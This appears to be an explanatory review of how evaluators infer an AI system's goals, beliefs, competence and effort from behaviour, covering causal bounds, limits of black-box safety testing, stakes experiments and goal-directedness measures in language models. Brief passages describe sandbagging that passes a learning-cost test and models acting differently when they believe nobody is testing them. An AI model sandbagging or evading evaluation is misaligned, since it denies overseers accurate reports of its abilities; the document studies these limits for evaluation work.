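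In the third row, the AI pursues its own idea of health rather than the recorded outcome. The assumption covers only patients who recover on record, and the AI might count any number of the others as healthy too. So even a 100% match would give −0.6 for B over A, instead of the original −0.4. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's utility relates to the recorded one, both minimums are −1 and nothing can be ruled out from the training data. The theorem therefore can't bound an unknown objective and beliefs together without an assumption linking the objective to the data.

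The fourth row describes a move from mostly young patients to older ones, and its bounds apply to patients at level 1. These bounds may not be sharp, so the AI could be more predictable than they suggest. The fifth row follows from a theorem that no data can rule out any decision if the AI learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know what the AI believes the change is.

An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. The observer then needs L(d) to exceed H(d′) by more than a margin λ, the rationality bound. With q = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the success rates at level 1 would have to differ by more than 0.375 instead of 0.25.

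Extra assumptions can also narrow the bounds. If the AI believed that no hidden cause affected both blood pressure and recovery, it would expect the success rates at level 1 to hold for everyone, and the gap for B over A would be exactly 0.5. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds under a weaker version of this assumption, in which a recorded variable accounts for the common causes. They also prove that grounding in several environments gives bounds at least as tight as grounding in one. The hospital's simplest option would be to train the AI on patients who take the second drug, because their results would then directly determine its preference.

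Several theorems support the idea that capable agents have world models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, under which an agent with a known utility function reveals its causal model if it performs almost optimally under many interventions. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent does not perform well across the goals it could reach, an observer can construct a false model that explains its policy equally well. General agents are typically close to optimal only in some parts of their environment, so grounding is more plausible there than elsewhere. It is least plausible for an AI model that has just failed a test, because its competence is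 in doubt.

Bellot and colleagues also acknowledge that their causal models exclude feedback and that their theorems assume unlimited data. An AI trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, would break the theorems' assumptions too. They don't use a model's stated predictions of its own behaviour in a new setting, because those predictions may be wrong.

### Perceived fairness and harm

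An observer may also want to know whether an AI's decisions are fair or harmful according to its own model. Under the definition of fairness that Bellot and colleagues adapt, an AI intends to be fair if its model assigns a person the same expected utility as it would if they belonged to a different group. The *fairness gap* is the difference between these two expected utilities.

The training data give the average utility for people in their actual group, but not the average the same people would have had in the other group, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the actual average is 0.7, the fairness gap lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The interval always has width 1 and contains 0, so behaviour can never show that an AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

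We can infer more from behaviour about perceived harm. Treatment B harms a patient, compared with A, if the patient would have recovered with A but doesn't recover with B. In the medical example, A works for 40% of patients and B fails for 40%. B harms 40% of patients if these are the same people, and nobody if everyone who would recover with A would also recover with B. A grounded AI could therefore believe that B harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients. If A worked for 90% of patients and B for only 30%, the AI would have to believe that B harms at least 60%.

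Both results concern the AI's beliefs about what would have happened otherwise. Watching the AI for longer in the same environment wouldn't narrow either range, because no patient receives both treatments and nobody observes the same person in both groups.

### Conditions that are rare in testing

Rare conditions make Bellot and colleagues' bounds useless even with unlimited data. If only one training patient in 1,000 had been at level 1, the observer could have ruled out a treatment only if success rates at that level differed by more than 999, which is impossible because they can differ by at most 1.

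Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies conditions that are rare in testing, without assuming that the system is competent or has a world model. The evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. For example, a self-driving car may be tested very little in snow, although some owners drive in snow on almost every trip. A language model may be tested on few toxic messages, although some users write little else.

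Let ε be the probability that a test meets the condition and δ the probability that a case in deployment does. Let L be the difference that the condition makes to the system's average loss, where loss runs from 0 to 1. The evaluator runs m independent tests and estimates the average loss in deployment. The system may be safe throughout, or it may behave exactly like the safe one except under the condition. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of these two systems is at least

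(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the probability that no test meets the condition, in which case the two systems produce the same results. Suppose ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, so the two systems' losses in deployment differ by 0.5. After 100 tests, the chance that none has met the condition is still 90%, and the minimum error is about 0.11. This figure is cautious, since an evaluator who has seen nothing unusual and guesses halfway between the two losses will be wrong by 0.25 whichever system is deployed. After 3,000 tests, the minimum falls to about 0.006.

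To meet the condition at least once with probability 1 − η, the evaluator needs about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests. With ε = 0.001, that is 2,996 tests for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. A condition that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many. So does a system that misbehaves in only a tenth of the cases where the condition holds, if the evaluator wants to see it misbehave.

Even an evaluator who has seen the misbehaviour needs to know δ, how often users will meet the condition, to estimate the loss in deployment. Ordinary tests don't measure δ. If the loss is 1 under the condition and 0 otherwise, the average loss in deployment equals δ, so if δ could be anything from 0 to 1, the average loss could be too. Only information about the deployment setting can narrow this range.

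An evaluator who suspects that snow matters can run every test in snow, which raises ε to 1. This works only for conditions that the evaluator thinks of and can create. Creating the condition is harder if a model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is testing it, because the evaluator then has to induce that belief. The experiments with Gemini suggest that a prompt may only get the model to role-play the belief.

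## Experiments that vary the stakes for people and for a trained classifier

Economists have run the two-stakes test on people. It works best when they offer money unexpectedly, just before the exam, because people then have no time to study and any rise in scores must come from effort. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Measuring Success in Education* to study why American teenagers do worse in mathematics than teenagers in Shanghai. On the 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, Shanghai ranked first and the United States 36th. A PISA result has no consequences for the student, so the gap could reflect ability, effort or both.

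Students at two American high schools and four in Shanghai took a 25-minute test of 25 old PISA questions. The trial's registry entry, Gneezy (2018), lists 447 American students and 656 in Shanghai. Just before the test, about half the students received an envelope containing $25 or a similar sum in renminbi. The researchers then took back $1 for each question a student got wrong or left blank. The other students earned nothing for their answers.

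Without the money, the Americans averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai students 20.5. In the working-paper version, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) estimated that the money raised the American score by 1.4 to 1.6 questions. The Shanghai score rose by about 0.2 questions, which could easily be chance. That version had only 280 Shanghai students, but the larger published sample led to the same conclusion.

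The paid American students attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions in the second half of the test, where unpaid students tended to give up. The share of attempted questions they got right was also about 4 points higher. That share should have fallen if they had mostly added guesses, so they weren't just guessing more.

If the score is treated as ability times effort, the American score rose from 0.41 to about 0.47 when students were paid. Average ability was therefore at least 0.47, and unpaid students tried about seven-eighths as many of the questions they could solve as paid students did. These figures are rough because 13 of the questions were multiple choice. They also set no upper limit on ability, since students may not have made a full effort for $25. Still, the gain was only about 15% of the gap between these particular American and Shanghai students.

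### What an unchanged score can mean

The Shanghai result may mean that the students were already trying fully without the money, or that they didn't care about it. The first seems more likely, because both paid and unpaid students kept answering questions to the end of the test. A small effect is also possible, because the Shanghai sample could reliably detect only effects of about one question or more, according to the registry entry.

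Some American scores hardly changed either. Gneezy and colleagues predicted each student's score from earlier exams and personal characteristics. The money led students at all levels to attempt more questions, but it raised scores mainly among those predicted to score above about 11. The weaker students tried harder but got few more questions right, presumably because they didn't know the material. This is better evidence of low ability than an unchanged score alone, because the extra attempts show that the money had an effect.

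A student may guess quickly because she is lazy or because she can't answer the question, so looking for signs of low effort without varying the pay would not have been enough to tell which.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues raised the stakes much further. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi puzzles that people often get wrong. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two of another kind for a bonus of either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income. The table compares the two bonuses.

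| Task | Right with the small bonus | Change in time spent with the large bonus | Change in share right, in points | Largest rise within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +35% | +10 | 18 |
| Chance of disease after a positive test, in probabilities | 11% | +47% | −3 | 4 |
| The same kind of problem, in counts with a diagram | 25% | +52% | +8 | 18 |
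| Logic puzzle with cards, about numbers and colours | 19% | +30% | −5 | 3 |
| Logic puzzle with cards, about drinkers and their ages | 59% | +28% | +3 | 14 |

Only the gain on the trick questions was statistically significant. A sixth task measured how far an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates, and the large bonus didn't reduce that influence. The researchers had asked 68 economists and students to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about a quarter.

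The extra time suggests that the students believed in the bonus and wanted it, but their failures don't show that they lacked the ability to solve the puzzles. In both card puzzles, the student has to decide which cards could reveal a broken rule, and the logic is identical. Changing the subject from colours to underage drinking raised the success rate by 40 points, while the data rule out a gain of more than 3 points from the bonus on the abstract colour version. Many students evidently had the relevant reasoning ability but failed to apply it to the abstract version, whatever bonus they were offered. Similarly, new scaffolding can reveal an ability in a language model that a promised reward does not.

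Students' confidence may also have limited the effect, since they rated it at 6.2 out of 7 on average for the card puzzles. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look for another, even for a month's income. Earlier research on choking under pressure found that high stakes can also make people worse at a task, which could cancel out the benefit of extra effort.

### When learning has a cost

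The formula score = k × e treats ability as fixed, whereas the online workers in Wang's model chose how much to learn before each decision. Wang assumed a specific cost function for learning. In 2015, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed how to test for costly learning without assuming a particular form for the cost.

Their test needs data on both what the person chose and what was true. A benchmark with known answers provides this. Suppose a model checks 100 files, half of which contain a bug, and gets one point for each correct label.

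| Model's label | Files with a bug | Files without a bug |
|---|---|---|
| "Bug" | 30 | 10 |
| "Fine" | 20 | 40 |

The first condition, which concerns choosing, is that replacing one label with the other everywhere it appears must not increase the model's points. If the model had labelled all its "bug" files "fine", it would have been right about 10 of them instead of 30, and if it had labelled all its "fine" files "bug", it would have been right about 20 instead of 40. The model passes because it made good use of whatever information it had.

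The second condition needs data from at least two levels of stakes. It requires that the model could not have earned more points in total by swapping how much it learned at one level with how much it learned at another. Suppose the model gets 70 labels right at one point each and 80 right at three points each, for a total of 70 + 240 = 310 points. With the swap, it would have earned 80 + 210 = 290. The swap leaves the total cost of learning the same, so the actual arrangement is better whatever that cost is. With more than two levels, no chain of such swaps may increase the total either. Data fit some cost of learning if and only if they pass both conditions.

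These data also put the cost of the extra learning between 10 and 30 points. At low stakes, the model did not learn enough to get 10 more answers right, which would have earned 10 points, so the cost was at least 10. At high stakes it did learn enough and gained 30 points, so the cost was at most 30.

A learner with a *fixed capacity* must meet a stricter condition. It can choose any way of learning within that capacity, so it should always use the one that earns the most points. The model above fails this condition because it got only 70 right at low stakes when it could have got 80.

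Suppose instead that the model got 80 right at low stakes and 70 at high stakes. Swapping would then gain 20 points, so no single cost of learning could explain the data. The high stakes might have made learning harder, as when people choke under pressure. The test therefore relies on its own exclusion restriction, that stakes affect the benefit of learning but not its cost.

Equal scores at both levels always pass this simple version of the test. They are consistent with a fixed capacity, but also with learning that takes so much effort that tripling the reward doesn't justify doing more of it. Enke and colleagues still think their results cast doubt on the idea that biases arise because people sensibly save effort. Their case is stronger than the scores alone suggest, because students spent extra time thinking and mostly gained nothing from it.

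### An X-ray classifier with a known objective

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, applied both conditions to CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for disease in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images, of which 1.3% were labelled as showing pneumonia. For each image, the network gives a score a between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average *loss*, a penalty that equals

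−β × log(a) if the image shows pneumonia, and

−(1 − β) × log(1 − a) if it doesn't.

The researchers trained networks with β set to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.99, a given error on a pneumonia image counts 99 times as much as the same error on another image. To reduce the effect of chance in training, they trained at least 400 networks for each weighting and averaged the scores each image received from networks that hadn't trained on it.

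For this loss, the choosing condition implies an exact formula. If the network's evidence puts the probability of pneumonia at γ, the best score is

a = βγ / [βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)].

With β = 0.5, the best score is γ. With β = 0.99, an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia should score 0.92. An observer who took that score as the network's estimate of the probability would call the network wildly overconfident, but the inflated score is optimal under this loss. Caplin and colleagues grouped the scores into tenths and plotted them against the actual rate of pneumonia in each group. The points lay close to the formula's curve for every weighting, so the networks appear to choose scores well given what they have learned.

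To test learning, the researchers judged each set of networks by all three losses. Before applying each loss, they used the formula to convert the scores to make the best use of the set's information under that loss. The table gives average losses multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Loss used for judging | Trained with β = 0.7 | Trained with β = 0.9 | Trained with β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
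| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The networks trained with β = 0.7 have the lowest loss in every row. If the networks were doing their best within a fixed capacity, the lowest loss in each row would belong to the networks trained on that row's loss. The differences between those networks and the β = 0.7 networks are small, at most about 0.4%, but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Networks trained with the most weight on pneumonia ended up with less useful information, even as measured by the loss they were trained on.

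The data only just fit a learner that finds learning costly. Swapping what the networks trained with β = 0.7 and β = 0.9 learned would reduce the loss at β = 0.9 by 2.529 hundred-thousandths and increase it at β = 0.7 by 2.548. The total would rise by 0.019 hundred-thousandths, so the condition holds. When the researchers repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, the condition held in only 53% of them. The test therefore does not reject costly learning, but it does not confirm it either. It could have rejected it, since any other assignment of the three sets of networks to the three losses would have broken the condition.

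The same inequalities bound the implied costs, in the same units. What the 0.7 networks learned must have cost between 2.529 and 2.548 more than what the 0.9 networks learned, and what the 0.9 networks learned must have cost between 4.463 and 9.938 more than what the 0.99 networks learned. Caplin and colleagues call these *pseudo-costs*. They don't measure electricity or computing time, and Caplin and colleagues claim only that the training process acts as if it had them. They compare them to implicit regularisation, the tendency of training methods to favour simpler solutions even when the training objective doesn't explicitly reward simplicity.

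The experiment can isolate competence because the researchers wrote the loss themselves, and the choosing test checked that the networks' scores fitted it. The only unknown was therefore what the networks had learned. In a study of people, both what a person wants and how hard she finds it to learn are unknown. With a language model, knowing what training rewarded is not enough to establish its goals, because it may pursue something else.

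### When the objective is unknown too

*Behavioral Economics Approach to Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, by the engineers Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy, instead treats an image classifier's priorities among different kinds of error as unobserved, and infers them together with the cost of learning.

In the file-checking example, the choosing condition puts bounds on such priorities. Suppose clearing a good file is worth 1 to the model and catching a bug is worth v. Labelling one group of files "bug" is the better choice if 30v is at least 10, and labelling the other group "fine" is the better choice if 40 is at least 20v. So v must lie between 1/3 and 2. The condition also excludes a preference for wrong labels, because a model with that preference would have swapped every label.

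These conclusions assume that every mistake comes from missing information and none from poor choices. Even then, as in the earlier theorems, the data can't rule out indifference or fix the scale of the values. A sandbagging model could also pass, because a model that recognised all 50 bugs but deliberately reported only 30 could produce exactly the same table. An evaluator who assumed that it wanted points would mistake the deception for costly learning.

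Uncertainty about how much a point is worth weakens the learning condition too. In a related theoretical paper, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) write the condition as a set of inequalities, one for each pair of situations:

cost(j) − cost(i) ≥ λᵢ × [payoff in i after learning as in j − payoff in i after learning as in i].

Here λᵢ is the weight the agent gives to payoffs in situation i. Caplin and Dean's condition sets every λᵢ to 1. If the weights can be any positive numbers, the inequalities take the same form as those in Afriat's theorem, a classic result on whether a consumer's purchases fit some utility function.

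Some data that no cost of learning can fit with equal weights can be fitted if the weights vary. One example is the model that got 80 right at one point each and 70 right at three points each. With equal weights, no cost of learning fits these results, but one does if a point has at least three times as much weight for the model in the first condition as in the second. An evaluator can therefore reject costly learning here only by assuming something about how the model values points.

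### A heavier penalty can weaken learning

In the three-weight experiment, raising β also shrank the overall loss. The average weight on an image was about 0.31 with β = 0.7 and 0.02 with β = 0.99, so learning could reduce the loss by less in the second set of networks. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by scaling the weights so that a network that knew only how common each class was had the same expected loss with and without the weighting.

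The researchers compared two ways of building a classifier for someone who considers errors on one class 99 times as bad as errors on the others. The first method trains on a loss with the 99-to-1 weights. The second trains on an unweighted loss and converts the scores afterwards. They ran each method five times and judged both by the weighted loss, which only the first method had trained on.

| Class with the extra weight | Average weighted loss, trained with weights | Average weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
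|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of picture | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees, among 100 kinds of picture | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Applying the weights afterwards was better every time, and the worst run with this method beat the best run of the other method in every case except infiltration. The picture results come from transformers, a different kind of network from the X-ray classifier, so the effect isn't limited to one architecture. The effect was smaller and less consistent when the researchers counted only the final classifications, which improved by 5.8% for pneumonia and not at all for an enlarged heart.

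Without the conversion step, the unweighted networks did worse on the weighted loss than those trained with the weights. Autor and colleagues conclude that the weights gave the networks the right incentive for choosing but a poorer one for learning.

Their explanation is that a network with a very heavy penalty for missing pneumonia should give a high score almost regardless of the evidence, so better evidence changes little. Suppose a network estimates a 50% chance that an image shows pneumonia, and further learning could move that estimate to either 30% or 70%. Under the unweighted loss, its best score would move from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7, and its expected loss would fall by 12%. Under the 99-to-1 loss, its best score would move from 0.99 to 0.98 or 0.996, and its expected loss would fall by only 6%.

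This explanation is less convincing for rare diseases. If the network starts at 1% and could move to either 0.5% or 1.5%, the same calculation gives a fall of about 2% without the weights and 5% with them, so the weights make learning more valuable. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities. Their X-ray networks also had to learn several diseases, and the weighting left little reward for telling the others apart, so the networks may have missed useful information. Whatever the mechanism, the measured losses show that changing the objective changed what the networks could do.

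This is direct evidence against assuming that competence stays the same when the stakes change. After the conversion, the networks trained to care about pneumonia did worse on a measure that rewards caring about it, so an observer who made that assumption might have wrongly concluded that they cared less about it.

The evidence applies most directly to models that were trained differently, such as two checkpoints from runs with different rewards. If an evaluator changes only the prompt, the weights stay the same, so the model keeps everything it learned in training. But if the model can reason at length or look things up, higher stakes could change how much it finds out during the test, as they did for the students in Nairobi.

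### Bounds that allow competence to change

An evaluator can weaken the exclusion restriction without giving it up. For the model that scored 0.4 at low stakes and 0.6 at high stakes, fixed competence implies that k was at least 0.6 and that the model tried exactly two-thirds as often at low stakes as at high stakes. If competence can change by any amount, neither score limits what competence could have been at the other stakes level. Competence at low stakes could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and the model might even have tried more often at low stakes than at high stakes.

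Now suppose competence at high stakes is within 10% of competence at low stakes. Competence at low stakes must then be at least 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The ratio of the two efforts is two-thirds multiplied by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, so it lies between 0.60 and 0.73. The evaluator can still reject the claim that the model tried on at least 80% of the tasks it could solve at low stakes, because that would require the higher stakes to have raised the model's competence by at least a fifth.

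## Experiments that compare what a language model can do with what it does

To interpret a change in the stakes, an evaluator has to know what the model values. Another way to learn about effort is to estimate competence separately, on simple tasks, and compare the estimate with what the model does on a harder one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with virtual blocks. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

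(observed score − random score) / (full-use score − random score).

The random score is the average from choosing every action at random. The full-use score is the best average that any policy with the model's relevant capabilities could reach. Suppose random play scores 10, the model scores 14 and full use of its capabilities would score 16. The ratio is then (14 − 10)/(16 − 10) ≈ 0.67. A ratio of 1 means that the model fully used its capabilities, which even a weak model can do, and a negative ratio means that it did worse than random play.

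The ratio corresponds to effort in the formula score = k × e. The model gained 4 points over random play, which is a possible gain of 6 multiplied by a ratio of 0.67. The observed score determines only the product, so the ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of the possible gain.

### Estimating competence from parts of a task

Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The prompt explains that readings are noisy and that repeating them helps. One reading of each block distinguishes an 8 cm block from a 9 cm one about 80% of the time, and averaging five readings of each raises this to about 97%.

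| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks that measure competence |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Split blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | The same, and also build the towers, with a 20% chance at each step of a random action and a 20% chance of irrelevant text | The same three, plus building specified towers |
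| Combined | The same, but with unknown heights | All five |

For Information Gathering, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder with the same errors. Suppose the true heights are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm and the simulation draws errors of −0.6, +0.1 and +0.7. The builder then estimates the heights as 8.4, 8.1 and 8.2 cm, so it picks the two that seem tallest, the first and third, and gets a tower of 16.5 cm instead of the possible 17 cm. The average of 10,000 such simulations is the full-use score.

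Small errors in the full-use score can noticeably change the ratio. With three blocks, random towers average 15 cm and perfect ones 16.25 cm, a range of 1.25 cm. If a model's towers average 16 cm, the ratio is 0.80 with a full-use score of 16.25 cm and 0.87 with a full-use score of 16.15 cm.

### What the eight models did

The researchers tested three of Google's Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet). Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. They did the runs in March and April 2025, and newer models have since superseded all eight, so the results are now mainly useful as a test of the method.

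Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. An online discussion of the work, *GDM paper*, puts these two above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It calls the measure mostly saturated, which would make it hard to tell whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7.

Models consistently took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built poor towers using only the readings it had.

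The number of readings is an imperfect sign of effort, though, because building the tallest tower doesn't require knowing every height precisely. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once, then measured only the two that seemed tallest three more times each. It built the tallest possible tower with an average of only 2.5 readings per block. The ratio avoids this problem because it depends on the tower's height, not the number of readings.

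A model's ratio can differ a lot from its score. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built towers as well within the larger task as they did on request, so their ratios were very high. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly on request but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their ratios were lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also gave them 15 blocks to stack and made the tower collapse partway. GPT-4 gave up in one run after its tower collapsed at five blocks, while Gemini 1.5 Pro started again after a collapse at 11 and stacked all 15. The models' willingness to rebuild matched their ranking on the main tasks, except among the Gemini models. This consistency suggests that the ratio reflects a trait of the model and not only the demands of one task, but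 that trait could be either a general lack of effort or a general weakness at long tasks.

The researchers then tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort on Information Gathering through prompts. Telling it to "really go for it" raised performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered performance, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below its full-use score. As with the students' cash bonus, a small response may mean only that the incentive was weak.

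### From one ratio to an interval

The full-use score is correct only if the model used all its ability on the subtasks and the subtasks cover every ability the whole task needs. The example with scores of 10, 14 and 16 can show what happens when either assumption fails.

Suppose the model held back on the subtasks, and full effort there would have led to a full-use score of 18. The true ratio is then 4/8 = 0.50, so 0.67 is too high. The experiment compares effort on the whole task with effort on its parts, just as testing at two levels of stakes reveals only relative effort. A model that sandbagged equally on both could get a ratio of 1 and appear fully goal-directed.

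Some evidence suggests that the models held back on the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues use the height-estimation task to measure competence, but they also treat the number of readings a model takes as a measure of its effort. With one exception, the models with higher ratios had a higher median number of readings. If the other models took fewer readings because they tried less hard, their errors make them look less competent than they are, and their ratios are too high. Nothing in the environment limits the number of readings, and averaging 100 of them would give the height of an 8 cm block to within about 0.08 cm. Arguably, then, any model that can keep measuring and take an average is almost perfectly competent at measuring.

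The opposite error occurs when the whole task needs an ability that no subtask measures, such as keeping track of readings from several blocks. If lacking that ability lowers the full-use score to 15, the true ratio is 4/5 = 0.80, so 0.67 is too low.

Everitt and colleagues looked for missing abilities of this kind. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the tasks, although on three of the four they needed a hint in the prompt to consider more than their first arrangement. To check whether long conversations made the models worse, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, then asked for the towers. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so conversation length is not the full explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

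But leading a model through the steps also tells it what to do next. The better results could mean the model was unwilling to take more readings without instructions, or couldn't keep to a plan without reminders. If keeping to a plan counts as a competence, part of the shortfall is due to incompetence.

An evaluator who can't rule out either error can still put a bound on how large each one could be. The table uses an assumed best possible score of 20 on the task.

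| What the evaluator allows | Full-use score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 16 | 0.67 |
| Holding back on subtasks hides up to 2 points | 16 to 18 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| A missing ability costs up to 1 point | 15 to 16 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Both errors, within these limits | 15 to 18 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Both errors, without limits | 14 to 20 | 0.40 to 1 |

The full-use score can't be below 14 because the model scored 14. In the last row, the subtasks don't narrow the interval that the observed score gives.

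A missing ability could explain a low ratio, but holding back on subtasks could not, because correcting for it would make the ratio lower still. The reverse is true of a high ratio. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 left some of its ability unused than that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all of its own. A ratio clearly above 1 would show that the subtask scores had underestimated competence. For example, a model that scored 17 when its subtask scores predicted 16 would have a ratio of 1.17.

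The method also works only for tasks whose results follow predictably from their parts, as *GDM paper* points out. It would be hard to apply to writing a persuasive essay or running a company.

Even a correct ratio of 0.67 wouldn't show what the model was pursuing, because the ratio is calculated only for the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have fine-tuned these models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might therefore be putting little effort into the tower task, or it might be competently pursuing brevity.

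### Knowing the right action without taking it

When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure more and then didn't, its text was evidence of what it knew. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures this *knowing-doing gap* directly by having a model choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Before each choice, the model has to calculate a value for each option that combines its average payoff so far with a bonus for options tried less often. The paper counts getting these values right as "knowing" and choosing the option with the highest value as "doing". Gemma 2 27B's reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but the model didn't reliably act on it.

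*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often a model judges correctly but acts wrongly with how often it judges wrongly but acts correctly. On tasks that all required an external tool, the first rate exceeded the second by 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B, but by only 1.96 points for the version that reasons before answering. The standard version often recognised that it needed a tool but didn't call one, which is good evidence that it failed to turn correct judgments into actions. This doesn't show that it was unwilling, because the two versions were trained differently and may differ in competence too.

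The standard of comparison also affects what a shortfall means. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of decisions, criticises benchmarks that compare an agent with an oracle that has extra information. In that comparison, the shortfall combines the effects of lacking information and of failing to act on information the agent had. *STOCKTAKE* instead uses a statistical policy that sees exactly what the agent sees. A score of 0 matches a policy that ignores the warning signs in the data, and a score of 1 matches the statistical policy. A low score therefore can't be explained by missing information, but it can still come from poor reasoning, which Everitt and colleagues' ratio is meant to exclude by adjusting the standard to each model.

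### Changing the maze but not its difficulty

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, treat capability as a confounder, because a model that consistently fails for lack of ability may look as if it lacks the goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid, including the walls. The researchers had first tried hiding parts of the grid, but even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends, and they couldn't easily tell whether such failures came from limited capability or a lack of goal-directedness.

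The experiment used 300 random grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, with ten runs of the model on each. On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Accuracy fell from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. We would expect accuracy to decline with difficulty if the model had the right goal and limited skill, but a model that gave up when the task became tedious could produce the same pattern.

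The researchers then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes do not affect difficulty, so a change in performance would have pointed to something other than skill. They found no significant differences, but the test can miss some biases. If the original random grids favour no direction, a model biased toward moving right would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and the average would stay the same.

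The researchers also added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The model made few suboptimal moves, but 75% of them went towards the key. On another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

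When two routes are equally good, taking the one with the key adds no steps, so even a very slight preference for keys would explain the choice. Detours are more informative because they add steps. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the goal in the prompt. As before, we can't tell from the moves alone whether this is a second objective or a planning error.

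### Reading the model's map

A model can also take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where it is. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. Their main probe took the activations from just before the model began to reason and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether that square held a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. Repeating this for every square gives a map of the grid as the model seems to represent it.

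The probe classified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly, but the maps were blurred. Arghal and colleagues report that the probe's most likely square for the agent was exactly right 83% of the time on the smallest grids and 40% on the largest. For the goal, the figures were 80% and 20%. The average error was still under two steps.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. These matched the best moves on the true grid 83.9% of the time on average. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can account for a substantial share of the failures.

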